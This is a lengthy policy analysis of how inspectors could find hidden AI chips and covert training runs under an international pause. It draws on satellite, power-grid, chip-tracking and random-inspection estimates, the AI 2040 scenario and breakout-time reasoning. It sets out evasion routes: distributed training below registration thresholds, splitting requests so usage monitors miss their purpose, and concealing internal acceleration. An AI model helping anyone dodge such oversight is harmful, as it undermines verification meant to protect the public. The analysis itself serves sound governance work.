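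## A hidden training run, in one large site or many small ones

Large AI projects are easier to find than small ones, which is reassuring only if the projects that stay hidden are too small to be dangerous. In 2026 several researchers tried to estimate how much dark compute there could be, meaning AI chips that no inspector knows about and no register lists. A government has the land and money to hide one large site, whereas a company hiding from its own government might spread its chips over many small ones.

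*How to Catch a GPU* divides the inspectors' job into three parts: making sure declared chips are used only for permitted work, keeping track of new chips, and finding chips that are already hidden. The paper predicts that finding hidden chips will be the first of these to become unworkable, because algorithmic progress lets developers do more with fewer chips.

### Signs of a large site

A data centre uses a lot of power, and its chips turn nearly all of it into heat, so it also needs a lot of cooling. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and usually has rows of tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Its chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside a small building looks unusual in a satellite image.

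A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents usually uses an air-cooled chiller like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling units look like those on 43% of American commercial buildings. Joshua Clymer wrote a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. In tests it found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may do better than the program. *How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that its threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on Clymer's analysis alone.

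Aircraft and drones can show details a few centimetres across and view a building from the side. But they show only the outside, and a state can close its airspace to them.

Electricity records can also reveal a data centre, because it uses almost the same amount of power day and night, and most businesses don't. But smelters, paper mills, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines also use power steadily. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some using as much as 500 megawatts. A data centre that uses only 100 kilowatts is hard to tell apart from millions of ordinary business customers. Inspectors also need the utility to hand over its records, which won't show a site that generates its own power.

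People and documents can help inspectors find a hidden site of any size. Inspectors can read building permits and sales records, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that they interview data-centre operators, hardware vendors and the technicians who install the cooling. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds suppliers of the many other specialised parts a data centre needs. But a small site employs fewer people and leaves fewer records.

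The table gives the ratings from *How to Catch a GPU* for sites that nobody is trying to hide. The last row assumes H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

| | 100 H100-equivalents | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Fail | Fail | Work | Work |
| Aerial images | Fail | Partly work | Work | Work |
| Electricity records | Fail | Partly work | Partly work | Work |
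| People and documents | Partly work | Partly work | Work | Work |
| Approximate power draw | 0.1 MW | 1 MW | 10 MW | 100 MW |
| Time to complete 10^26 operations | 40 years | 4 years | 5 months | 15 days |

Two other methods have narrower uses. Signals intelligence can pick up a site's traffic with the outside world, but the heavy traffic that training generates stays on the site's internal network. Ground sensors can detect vibration from cooling equipment, even when the equipment is underground, but only from nearby. They can confirm a suspicion but are no use for searching a whole country.

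Concealment weakens every detection method. *How to Catch a GPU* considers a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents difficult to hide, but cannot rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000. That is worrying because even a site of 10,000 could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in five months.

The range will also shift upwards. Satellites and electricity records reveal how much power a site uses rather than how many chips it has, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. If that continues for three years, a 10-megawatt site will hold about 41,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000. Inspectors would have to get steadily better at finding small sites to keep the amount of computing power that can be hidden from growing.

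### Counting chips from the factory

Inspectors could also start from the chip factories. TSMC makes almost all advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory those chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, and that inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered building. They would then have to search only for chips made before the agreement.

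*How to Catch a GPU* uses data from Epoch AI covering 20.2 million chips, of which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. The paper estimates that investigators could trace many of these 4.5 million too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. It uses that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

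This ceiling is too high to usefully limit the size of any one site. A site with a million H100-equivalents would be larger than any data centre Epoch AI lists, and nobody could hide it from a satellite. A more realistic danger is that the same chips could be spread across a hundred sites of 10,000 each. Inspectors may also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. When Epoch AI catalogued large data centres from public sources, it located only 15% of the chips.

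The count can also be wrong by as much as the ceiling. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records an April correction of about 1 million H100-equivalents, around 5% of the total, in the "Other" category, where hidden chips would be most likely to appear. Epoch AI also reports that new computing capacity doubles every nine months, and that Broadcom alone shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of one type of chip in the third quarter of 2026. If a register always missed 5% of the stock, the number of missing chips would grow as fast as the stock.

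A count of chips can be checked against an estimate of the work they do. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two estimates of the computing power available to China. One, based on chip shipments, domestic production, smuggling and access to Western data centres, is about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The other, based on how much computing China's AI industry needs, is about 2.8 million, though its author admits to a lot of guesswork. The estimates are impressively close, but the gap of about 100,000 H100-equivalents is still as large as the largest hidden site that inspectors worry about.

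### Chips that have already gone missing

US export controls have unintentionally tested chip tracking. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so if the median is right, more than half of the smuggled chips have left no public evidence.

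Trade figures also suggest large-scale smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Investigators have usually been slow to discover smuggling. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for chips that need a signal from a mobile network, describes several American prosecutions. In October 2026, for example, police arrested the owner of a Californian server company on charges of sending more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. In each case, investigators reconstructed the route from shipping and payment records months or years later. Physical checks can fail too. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports an allegation that smugglers used replica servers to pass American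 inspections after shipping the real ones. Inspectors therefore need to test whether the servers work as well as count them.

These cases show that hundreds of thousands of chips can escape one government's controls, but not that they could escape every government's. Many smuggled chips are probably in ordinary commercial data centres that Chinese officials know about, and those officials could register the chips if China joined an agreement and kept to it. If the Chinese government itself were cheating, it would start with a large stock of chips that other countries couldn't count.

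### Data centres under water

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* warned in 2025 that inspectors would struggle to find underwater data centres. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examined whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents this way, and concluded that it could in principle but would probably choose somewhere else.

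Small underwater data centres already exist. Microsoft kept a capsule of 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander runs commercial capsules off Hainan. Microsoft's capsule used 0.24 megawatts, whereas a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 150 to 200 megawatts.

Undersea cables could deliver that much power, and seawater is good for cooling. Repairs would be much harder. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 chips would have a fault every half-hour. Common repairs include unplugging a part by hand or cleaning dust off a cable. A wealthy state could install a lot of spare equipment instead of making repairs, but Teague and colleagues expect this to be expensive and slow.

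Once the site was running, inspectors would have trouble finding it. The sea would usually disperse the heat before a satellite could detect it. An underwater microphone would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 kilometres to pick up the site's hum, which would probably mean placing it inside the state's territorial waters. The hum might also sound like a wind farm or a pumping station.

Construction would be much easier to notice. The site would need dozens of steel pressure vessels, which only a limited number of shipyards can build, and a ship that can lay power cables at sea, of which there are perhaps 20 to 30 in the world. Analysts can track these ships with radar satellites and the transponders that commercial vessels carry. Ships returning for repairs might also reveal the site. Tracking helps only if analysts are watching at the time, and they would have had no reason to look at a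 cable laid before the agreement took effect.

Teague and colleagues think a state that wanted to cheat would find it easier to use an underground site or an ordinary-looking industrial building than a site at sea. Their study is therefore a reason to worry less about sites at sea, though it doesn't make hidden sites on land any easier to find.

### Why training needed one building, and how that is changing

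In conventional training, many chips work on the same model at once. Each chip processes different examples and calculates how the model's weights should change. The chips then combine these changes and update the weights. They exchange huge amounts of data at every step, so developers put the chips in one building and connect them with very fast links.

A distributed training method called DiLoCo needs far less communication between sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. The sites then average their changes, and all continue from the result. If they do this every 50 steps instead of every step, they exchange data one-fiftieth as often, and they can also compress the data. Ordinary internet connections may then be fast enough.

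Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, modelled what a secret developer could do with this method under MIRI's draft treaty. The treaty requires owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, so the hidden sites in the model stay at or below that size. Rahman, who works at MIRI, calculates:

useful compute = raw compute × η × χ

Here η is the fraction of the work that remains useful after the developer splits it between sites. Exchanging data less often wastes only about 2–10%. The main loss occurs because the copies drift apart as they train on different data, so averaging them loses part of what each has learned. With many sites, this can waste as much as 85% of the compute. The second factor, χ, is a penalty for training too small a model for too long because the model has to fit in a small site's limited memory.

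Rahman's cheapest options give these results:

| Size of run before the penalty χ | Hidden sites | Cost of hardware | Useful compute after χ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 operations | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 operations | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Rahman concludes that a developer could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold without registering a cluster. But the last column shows that such a run provides much less useful compute than its nominal size suggests. Going from 10^25 to 10^26 operations multiplies the cost by about 124 and the useful compute by only 3.3. For $3.8 billion, the developer gets the equivalent of about 4% of the largest training run that Epoch AI lists. Rahman thinks the penalty is somewhat too large in milder cases, since developers often prefer a smaller model that is cheaper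 to run.

The figures for the largest runs are very uncertain. The biggest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 operations. The run in the last row is about 200 times larger, and losses at that scale might be better or worse than Rahman assumes. The result for small runs is more certain. A run of 10^24 operations, the limit in MIRI's draft, needs only two sites.

A pause also makes slow training more worthwhile. Normally a developer gains little from a very long run, because a rival who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money will overtake it. The longest run worth starting lasts:

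T = 1/(g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware performance per dollar, software efficiency and spending. At recent rates, T is about four and a half months. If an agreement slowed these rates to 6%, 50% and 3%, T would be about two years. A secret developer could then do more with the same chips, but inspectors would have about two years to find them.

A developer might also rent chips under several names and keep each job below the size that cloud companies have to report. Seferis and Fist (2026) argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that regulators could probably detect this. They expect fewer than ten cloud companies to be able to host frontier training, and these companies already record how many chips each customer uses and how much data moves in and out. The companies would have to check who their customers are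 and report large jobs to a common regulator, which would need agreement between governments. A cloud company in a country outside the agreement might not check its customers or report their jobs.

### A limit on memory

MIRI's draft treaty originally measured clusters only by their processing speed. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so an unregistered cluster could hold a much larger model than MIRI had intended. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) announced a change to the draft that would also require owners to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

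Rahman estimates that this would reduce the largest model an unregistered site could hold from 240 billion weights to about 91 billion. A secret developer would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality. Rahman also estimates that a run of 10^25 operations would cost roughly 50% more. A month earlier, MIRI had said that the limit nearly doubles the cost of training frontier-scale models.

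Doubling a $31 million bill would not deter a government or a large technology company, but the extra sites could, because each needs chips, electricity, a building and people to install and repair the equipment. Suppose each site independently has a 1% chance of being reported. The chance of at least one report is 29% with 34 sites and 82% with 170. The 1% is invented, but the calculation shows why a memory limit and a reward for whistleblowers work well together.

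Rahman rates the main countermeasures like this:

| Measure | Against a company or other private group | Against a state |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low |

The location checks would time a chip's replies to servers at known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves the chip is nearby. Today's chips don't have this feature, and Rahman says manufacturers can't add it to many of those already in use. It will therefore be years before a register can rely on it.

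### Looking for small sites in the power supply

Satellites can't pick out a site with 16 chips, but electricity meters might reveal one. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling would draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households. That practically rules out an ordinary home and leaves about 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States as possible sites, since the others use less than 25 kilowatts on average.

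Very few of these buildings use electricity as steadily as a training site. Engineers measure steadiness by the load factor, which is average use divided by peak use. A typical business has a load factor of about 0.5 because it closes at night, while a site that trains around the clock has one close to 1. In one sample of 796 buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. Inspectors could visit every building with a load factor that high, so a hidden site with its own meter would be easy to find.

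Utilities already look for customers with unusual electricity use. According to court filings, Sacramento's utility gave police the addresses of customers who used more than about 3.8 kilowatts on average, which can indicate indoor cannabis growing. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 sites, which would mean each drew about as much power as 16 H100s. The utility, BC Hydro, installed smart meters and compared the power entering parts of its network with the power that customers' meters recorded. It says the programme cut theft by more than 80%.

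This is a good precedent for finding sites of that size, but it took years. Before BC Hydro had smart meters, it caught perhaps a tenth of the electricity thieves each year. Comparing supply with meter readings also detects only unpaid power use, and a secret AI developer can afford to pay for its power.

Parshall also tested whether the rhythm of a training run shows up farther along the power lines. It often did, but a national search would raise so many false alarms that inspectors would soon ignore them all. The United States has about 200,000 local distribution lines, so even one false alarm a day on each would produce six million a month.

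A site is hardest to detect when it shares a meter with a much larger business. Meter readings alone won't reveal it, so Parshall uses them to identify the businesses large enough to hide such a site, and then asks how many of them, chosen at random, inspectors would have to visit.

### How many random inspections it would take

In Parshall's example, a two-year training run of 10^26 operations, with 16 H100s at each site, would need about 130 sites. Parshall assumes that each host business must use at least five times as much power as the site, which leaves about 235,000 possible hosts in the United States.

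One random visit has a 130/235,000 chance of finding a hidden site, or about 1 in 1,800. The chance that k visits all miss is:

(1 − 130/235,000)^k

For a 95% chance of finding at least one site, this has to equal 5%, so:

k = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 130/235,000) ≈ 5,400

If inspectors never visit the same place twice, they need slightly fewer visits, about 5,350, or around 2,700 a year over two years. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, does about 30,000 inspections a year, so 2,700 a year is realistic for a large country. A 50% chance of detection, which was enough to deter cheating in one of the earlier examples, would take only about 1,250 visits in total.

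Inspectors would probably find a site well before the run ended. If all the sites operate from the start and the visits are evenly spaced, the chance of finding one is 53% within six months and 78% within a year.

The calculation assumes that inspectors know how big the hidden sites are and recognise one whenever they visit it. The next table shows Parshall's figures, rounded, for a 95% chance of detection with and without these assumptions.

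| Size of run | Hidden 16-chip sites | Inspections a year | If inspectors overlook half the hidden sites they visit | If inspectors don't know the size of the sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 13 | 24,100 | 48,200 | 40,000 |
| 10^26 operations | 131 | 2,650 | 5,300 | 6,700 |
| 10^27 operations | 1,313 | 270 | 530 | 800 |

Random inspections work much better against large runs, because there are more sites to find. Finding a run of 10^25 operations could require more inspections than OSHA makes. Whether inspectors can safely miss a run that small depends on how much algorithms have improved.

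A memory limit also helps. In Parshall's model, it raises the number of sites required for a run of 10^26 operations from 131 to 298, which reduces the number of inspections needed from about 2,650 a year to 1,170.

Rahman estimates that a run of the same size would need 4,706 sites, partly because the estimate is based on slower connections between them. If that is correct, about 150 random visits over the two years would be enough. Distributed training is easier to catch when it is less efficient, because it needs more sites. Improvements in the technique would therefore help a secret developer both by making the run cheaper and by leaving inspectors fewer sites to find.

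Finding one site might not stop the run, since some newer methods let the other sites continue without it. Rahman therefore recommends inspecting all the suspected sites at the same time. But in the basic DiLoCo method, every site holds a complete copy of the model. If inspectors seized a working copy, the participants could study it with the interpretability tools they developed for their own models. They might learn how dangerous the secret project was, which could help them decide how urgently to respond.

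### Whose meters and whose territory

Parshall's calculation is about a government searching its own country. It assumes that the government can trust the electricity data, that utilities will share them and that inspectors can enter thousands of private businesses. About 85% of commercial meters in the United States are smart meters, which record use at least every hour. A country with fewer of them would have worse data. The number of visits needed rises in proportion to the number of possible hosts. Parshall leaves out sites that generate their own power, and notes that more efficient chips would make detection harder.

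Foreign inspectors would be in a much weaker position. Rahman cites as a precedent the 18 short-notice inspections a year that the United States and Russia made of each other's nuclear sites between 2011 and 2022. Parshall's example needs about 150 times as many, at businesses with no obvious connection to AI. It is hard to imagine China or the United States allowing the other to do that.

Each government would have to search its own territory and persuade the others that it had searched properly. *How to Catch a GPU* doesn't cover how the United States and China could check each other's searches. A search would still help catch a company that hides from its own government, but it would do little to expose a government that is itself cheating, because that government controls the inspectors and can pressure the utilities.

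Such a government also has less reason to accept the losses of distributed training, since it could put its chips in one well-hidden site. Other countries could search for that site by satellite without permission, look for missing chips, and find people willing to talk.

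## The covert project in the AI 2040 scenario

A government with one well-hidden site still has to build something dangerous there before anybody finds it. *AI 2040* (2026) estimates how long it would take to build. The scenario is by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, and describes Plan A, the group's view of what governments should do.

In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down the existing ones and put nearly all of them in data centres that both sides can inspect. Companies keep building stronger models, up to a limit that rises at the same rate for both countries. In the mid-2030s they stop at "top-expert-dominating AI", which matches the best human experts, and spend several years using it for alignment research.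 Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, report that the scenario's authors give something like this a 5–20% chance of happening.

### Half a million chips against two hundred million

In one branch of the scenario, China cheats and runs a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and about half of them are used for AI research and development. The covert project therefore has 0.25% of all the chips, or one chip for every 200 used for AI research and development.

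Those 100 million research chips belong to many companies, so it is fairer to compare a covert project with a single developer. In the comments on Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), a member of the scenario's team wrote that a covert project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that leading laboratories had before the deal.

One reader took the branch to mean that the covert project reaches top-expert AI in about 2043 and superintelligence a year later. They asked why it would need more than ten years for work that the leading companies were about to finish in one. One author replied that compute is a key driver of progress and the project has very little.

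A rough calculation supports this. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, reports the authors' estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. (An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, so that progress speeds up.) If the same relationship holds for smaller amounts of compute, a project with a thirtieth of the compute is slower by a factor of:

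5^(log₁₀ 30) ≈ 11

A year's work would then take 11 years. But this result depends heavily on the fivefold estimate. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* doubted that extra chips could speed research up so much, because some experiments take a week to give a result however many chips are available. If that is right, a shortage of chips may also slow research down less.

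| Speed-up from ten times the compute | Time for a project with 1/30 of the compute to do one year's work |
|---|---|
| 5 times | 11 years |
| 3 times | 5 years |
| 2 times | 2.8 years |

Amodei forecast that reliable interpretability would take 5 to 10 years, or until 2035 at the latest. If the deal starts in 2030, the participants have plenty of time in the first case. In the last case, the covert project could finish in late 2032, more than two years before the end of his forecast range.

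The size of the covert project is also uncertain. In a comment on the group's *Additional Research for Plan A*, a reader quotes the group's estimate for a competent Chinese effort that begins diverting chips a year before the deal. Such an effort would get between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, three times the number in the branch, though inspectors might find some of them later. With that many chips, the 11 years would shrink to five. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

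Half a million chips, though few by the standards of 2029, would have nearly as much computing power as the largest data centre on Epoch AI's current list. At the speeds assumed in the previous section, they could repeat the largest known training run in about 15 days. Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips already smuggled into China is even larger. But a project that lasts a decade has to replace its chips. One critic of the scenario thinks most would break after about five years of use, which would badly hurt a project with no new supply.

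AI 2040 gives a covert project about a 10% chance of reaching top-expert AI undetected before 2040. It gives the deal about a 50% chance of dissolving or badly weakening by then, so it rates an open breakdown about five times as likely as a successful secret project.

### How better methods weaken a fixed limit

A covert project with a fixed number of chips still becomes more capable as methods improve. Suppose new methods multiply what a given amount of compute can achieve by r each year. After t years, the same compute is worth r^t times as much. A project with a thirtieth of a laboratory's original compute can then match what the laboratory could originally do after:

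t = ln 30 / ln r

The value of r during a pause is a guess. One of the scenario's authors imagines a covert project that improves its algorithms by a factor of ten or a hundred in about ten years, which makes r 1.26 or 1.58. Rahman's assumption for a world with an agreement is between the two, at 50% a year (r = 1.5). The last two rows of the table use purely illustrative rates for a pause that limits chips but not research.

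| Yearly gain (r) | What a ceiling of 10^25 operations is worth after 3 years | After 10 years | Years for the covert project to make up a factor of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.26 | 2 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 14.8 |
| 1.58 | 4 × 10^25 | 10^27 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 8 × 10^25 | 10^28 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^29 | 3.1 |

To keep the permitted capability constant, regulators would have to lower the ceiling as fast as methods improve. If r is 2, a ceiling of 10^25 operations has to fall to about 10^24 after three years and 10^22 after ten. Eventually the ceiling would restrict university-owned computers. Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that no agreement between countries that distrust each other could survive this, because anyone might be hiding a few supercomputers.

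Some algorithmic improvements work only with a lot of compute. One commenter estimates, without giving evidence, that these make up about 90% of algorithmic progress. If that share is measured on a logarithmic scale, a hundredfold gain at the frontier would give a small project only about a 1.6-fold gain. A state with half a million chips could probably use more of the progress.

A completely new kind of learning algorithm would be much worse for the plan. Several critics expect researchers to find one that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware, perhaps by imitating the brain. A member of the team replied that such sudden leaps are rare, and that people have thought about brain-like designs for a long time without success. That is reasonable evidence about what human researchers will find, but weaker evidence about the 2030s, when millions of expert-level AI systems might be looking for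 such an algorithm.

### Why the authors prefer more chips to better methods

Plan A requires companies to publish their research while keeping their models' weights secret. It predicts that publication will slow research, because companies have less reason to look for discoveries they can't keep to themselves. But publication also gives the covert project every new method, including any for interpretability.

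AI 2040 therefore proposes that the participants improve their models mostly by adding chips. If they instead published methods that improved models as much as a hundredfold increase in compute, the covert project could use those methods to make its 500,000 chips do the work of 50 million. If the participants got the same improvement by using a hundred times as many chips, the covert project's chips could do no more than before.

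This works only if regulators can hold back new methods. According to a podcast host who interviewed one of the authors, the author accepted that this would depend mostly on regulation and that publication wouldn't be enough. A critic doubts that regulators could slow research by more than a factor of two. In the critic's example, a company publishes a paper on training data that makes its model more pleasant to use, and the model also turns out to be slightly smarter. By the time officials have discussed it, several other companies have copied the technique. A covert project could also use published methods that regulators had forbidden.

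Davidson's main objection is that the extra chips are "dry tinder". In the scenario, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. On the authors' fivefold estimate, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. Delays in experiments make the 2040 figure hard to believe, but even a few months would leave little time to study the resulting systems.

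Adding chips therefore makes a covert project relatively weaker and an open breakdown more dangerous. A country that took back a thousandth of the chips in 2040 would have ten times the world's 2030 stock. AI 2040 considers a breakdown much more likely than a successful covert project, so the added danger is a serious drawback.

Davidson leans towards freezing the number of chips at first and improving software slowly. Participants could easily add chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy chips they had already built. He acknowledges that software leaks to covert projects more easily, and suggests favouring methods that need huge amounts of compute or that run badly on the chips a covert project is likely to have.

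Interpretability matters more under Davidson's alternative. He thinks adding chips lets developers run very large models whose written reasoning people can read, while improving software favours smaller models that reason in their internal activity. Inspectors would need interpretability tools to follow the smaller models' reasoning.

### Stolen models and AI researchers

A covert project could skip most of the work by stealing a finished model. To prevent this, Plan A limits each data centre's connections so tightly that copying the weights out would take decades, and requires everyone to be searched for storage devices as they leave. In written testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026, Mahmood described a state-backed Chinese campaign to extract and steal American AI technology, so the participants would have to expect serious attempts at theft.

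The covert project might also use the participants' models as an ordinary customer would. The team expects monitoring to make it very hard to use a legal top-expert model for secret AI research. But a customer could ask for small, harmless-looking pieces of work, and the monitors would have to recognise their purpose.

If the covert project stole a research system, it would still be short of chips to run it on, but it would have less work left to do. The estimate of 11 years assumes that a year's work remains. If the stolen model were only one month short of the dangerous level, the same calculation would give 11 months.

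A deal's start date matters for the same reason. In the scenario, the deal takes effect about a year before AI systems can fully automate coding. One of the authors says covert projects are much more worrying if the deal begins after that point, and would prefer it to begin well before. A country that already has automated researchers could copy them to a secret site before the first inspection.

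### Whether a long pause uses up the lead

A reader of the scenario objected that if a covert project can catch up during the pause, the participants will have used up their entire lead by the end. One of the authors replied that lie detectors and better ways to verify what AI chips are doing would make the participants very confident by 2040 that no covert project existed. Even without these, the author thought inspectors would very probably find a project of this size.

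Elsewhere in the discussion, an author estimated about a two-thirds chance that lie detectors of this kind would be possible with top-expert AI, and said that the plan's merits didn't depend on them. The confidence about 2040 does partly depend on them, because if they don't work, the participants are left with ordinary inspections.

The answer also doesn't restore the American lead over China, which the plan deliberately gives up. According to Davidson, the United States has about ten times China's compute before the deal but less than twice as much in 2040, and both countries have the same published methods. If the deal then failed, neither could expect to stay ahead long enough to study its next model. But two commentators Mowshowitz discusses in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* think China would refuse any agreement that kept it behind.

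Some critics would rather dismantle chip production. One proposes that the two countries destroy many of their existing chips, the factories, and the machines that print the most advanced chips. The critic thinks rebuilding these and training new frontier models would take 10 to 20 years even if everyone tried. China's recent experience makes that estimate plausible. According to press reports cited by another commenter, China began trying to build such a machine in about 2019, finished a prototype in 2025 with help from former ASML employees, and hopes to make working chips with it by 2028.

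The same critic is less worried about covert projects and thinks espionage would have more than a 70% chance of discovering one. A secret superintelligence would also have less to work with in a world without large data centres and robot factories. It would have to build its own, and people would probably notice.

One author agreed that dismantling chips might be as good as Plan A or better. However, a covert project becomes more valuable when nobody else has many chips. A hidden stock of 100,000 would give little advantage in a world with hundreds of millions, but might give a decisive one if the rest had been destroyed. The author imagined such a project slowly improving its methods until 2040, when it would be a few years from automating AI research and governments would still be arguing about how to restart development.

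Dismantling would give interpretability researchers more years but leave them with fewer chips and probably older models to study. It is better suited to people who think alignment needs decades of new theory than to people who expect powerful AI systems to do most of the research.

### Breakout time as a way to set the limit

Participants could choose the limit based on the breakout time, which is how long a cheater would need to get from the permitted level to a dangerous one. Similarly, the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was meant to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other countries would have time to react.

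A model may be harmless in itself and still be too advanced to permit, if a cheat could turn it into a dangerous one before anybody noticed. The condition is:

breakout time > time to detect + time to respond

In the earlier calculation, if the limit leaves a year's work for a leading laboratory, a covert project with a thirtieth of that laboratory's compute has a breakout time of 11 years. The breakout time falls to 2.7 years if the limit leaves only three months' work, or to 2.2 years if it leaves a year's work but the covert project has a third of the laboratory's compute. Participants can therefore lengthen the breakout time by permitting less capable models or by leaving fewer chips for a cheat to divert.

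Uranium enrichment is easier to plan for than AI development. The second half of the material for a bomb takes as much work as the first, whereas AI models help to build their successors, so the last stage of developing a dangerous system may be the fastest. Estimates of breakout time should therefore allow for a large error. If governments need a year to react and the estimate could be three times too long, they should aim for an estimated breakout time of three years.

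The limit also has to tighten whenever somebody publishes a more efficient training method, because the breakout time shrinks. The participants then have to permit fewer chips or weaker models, and they might even have to delete the weights of their strongest models. Tightening the limit would work only down to the level of the best models whose weights are already public, since nobody can recall those.

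Deleting the strongest models would hurt interpretability research, because they are usually the ones most worth studying. Researchers could still study weaker models, but they wouldn't know whether their results held for models capable enough to be dangerous.

### A company that hides its own acceleration

A state that cheats can use only the chips it can hide, but a company hiding an acceleration from its own government can use all its ordinary chips in known buildings, because it only has to hide what it runs on them. The company therefore doesn't have the covert project's factor-of-11 disadvantage. If it is a year from a dangerous system, it needs at most that long, and probably less once AI does much of the research.

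The developer might want secrecy because the government could shut the project down, slow it or take it over. Competitors who learned of the progress might also speed up, and foreign spies might try harder to steal the model. A government that knew about the project might itself want to hide it from the public.

Using AIs as researchers would make the secret easier to keep. They can't go home or talk to a journalist, and the company can read everything they write and erase what they remember. A small group of senior people could direct thousands of them while other employees worked on ordinary products without knowing how fast the research was going. At the Soviet programme's rate of defection, a group of 50 people would produce one defector every 10,000 years, or one a century if its members were a hundred times as likely to defect.

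Sceptics point out that such a company would need a lot of money, and that investors like to see customers. But the company could keep selling weaker models, and private investors will put large sums into promising projects. OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025, and private investors paid for the Channel Tunnel, which cost about $21 billion in today's money.

Huge data centres are hard to hide, but they look the same from outside whether a company uses them to serve customers or to do secret research. Officials could compare the company's computing capacity with the amount its customers use and ask what the rest is for. They would need reliable figures for both, and today only the company has those.

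An employee who did speak out might not be believed. AI companies and their admirers make extraordinary claims so often that "our AI is doing its own research" could sound like advertising. A dishonest company could also spread false rumours in advance so that people would ignore a true report. Internal records, such as a log of a model carrying out a research project by itself, would be more convincing.

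Another objection is that progress will be gradual and competition will leave little reward for a secret jump. If only one or two companies have enough compute to attempt one, a government can concentrate on watching them. This is the most encouraging of the objections, but the government has to be watching already, because a project that couldn't stay secret for ten years might easily stay secret for the few months that an acceleration takes.

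One remedy is to limit how far a company's internal models can get ahead of the ones it releases. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay critical of the plan, names this as one of two elements its author likes. But a company may have good reasons not to release a model, as Anthropic did when it halted general releases to improve safety. Forcing companies to release whatever they build could spread dangerous models, so governments would instead need to see the internal ones.

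Interpretability is more useful here than against a foreign covert project, because the company's own researchers may already have tools that work on the model doing the secret research. Managers would have to give those researchers access to the project and wait for their results. If the AI systems were producing a new model every few weeks, the company would replace each model before a two-month check of it was finished.

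## MIRI's draft treaty and the states that stay outside it

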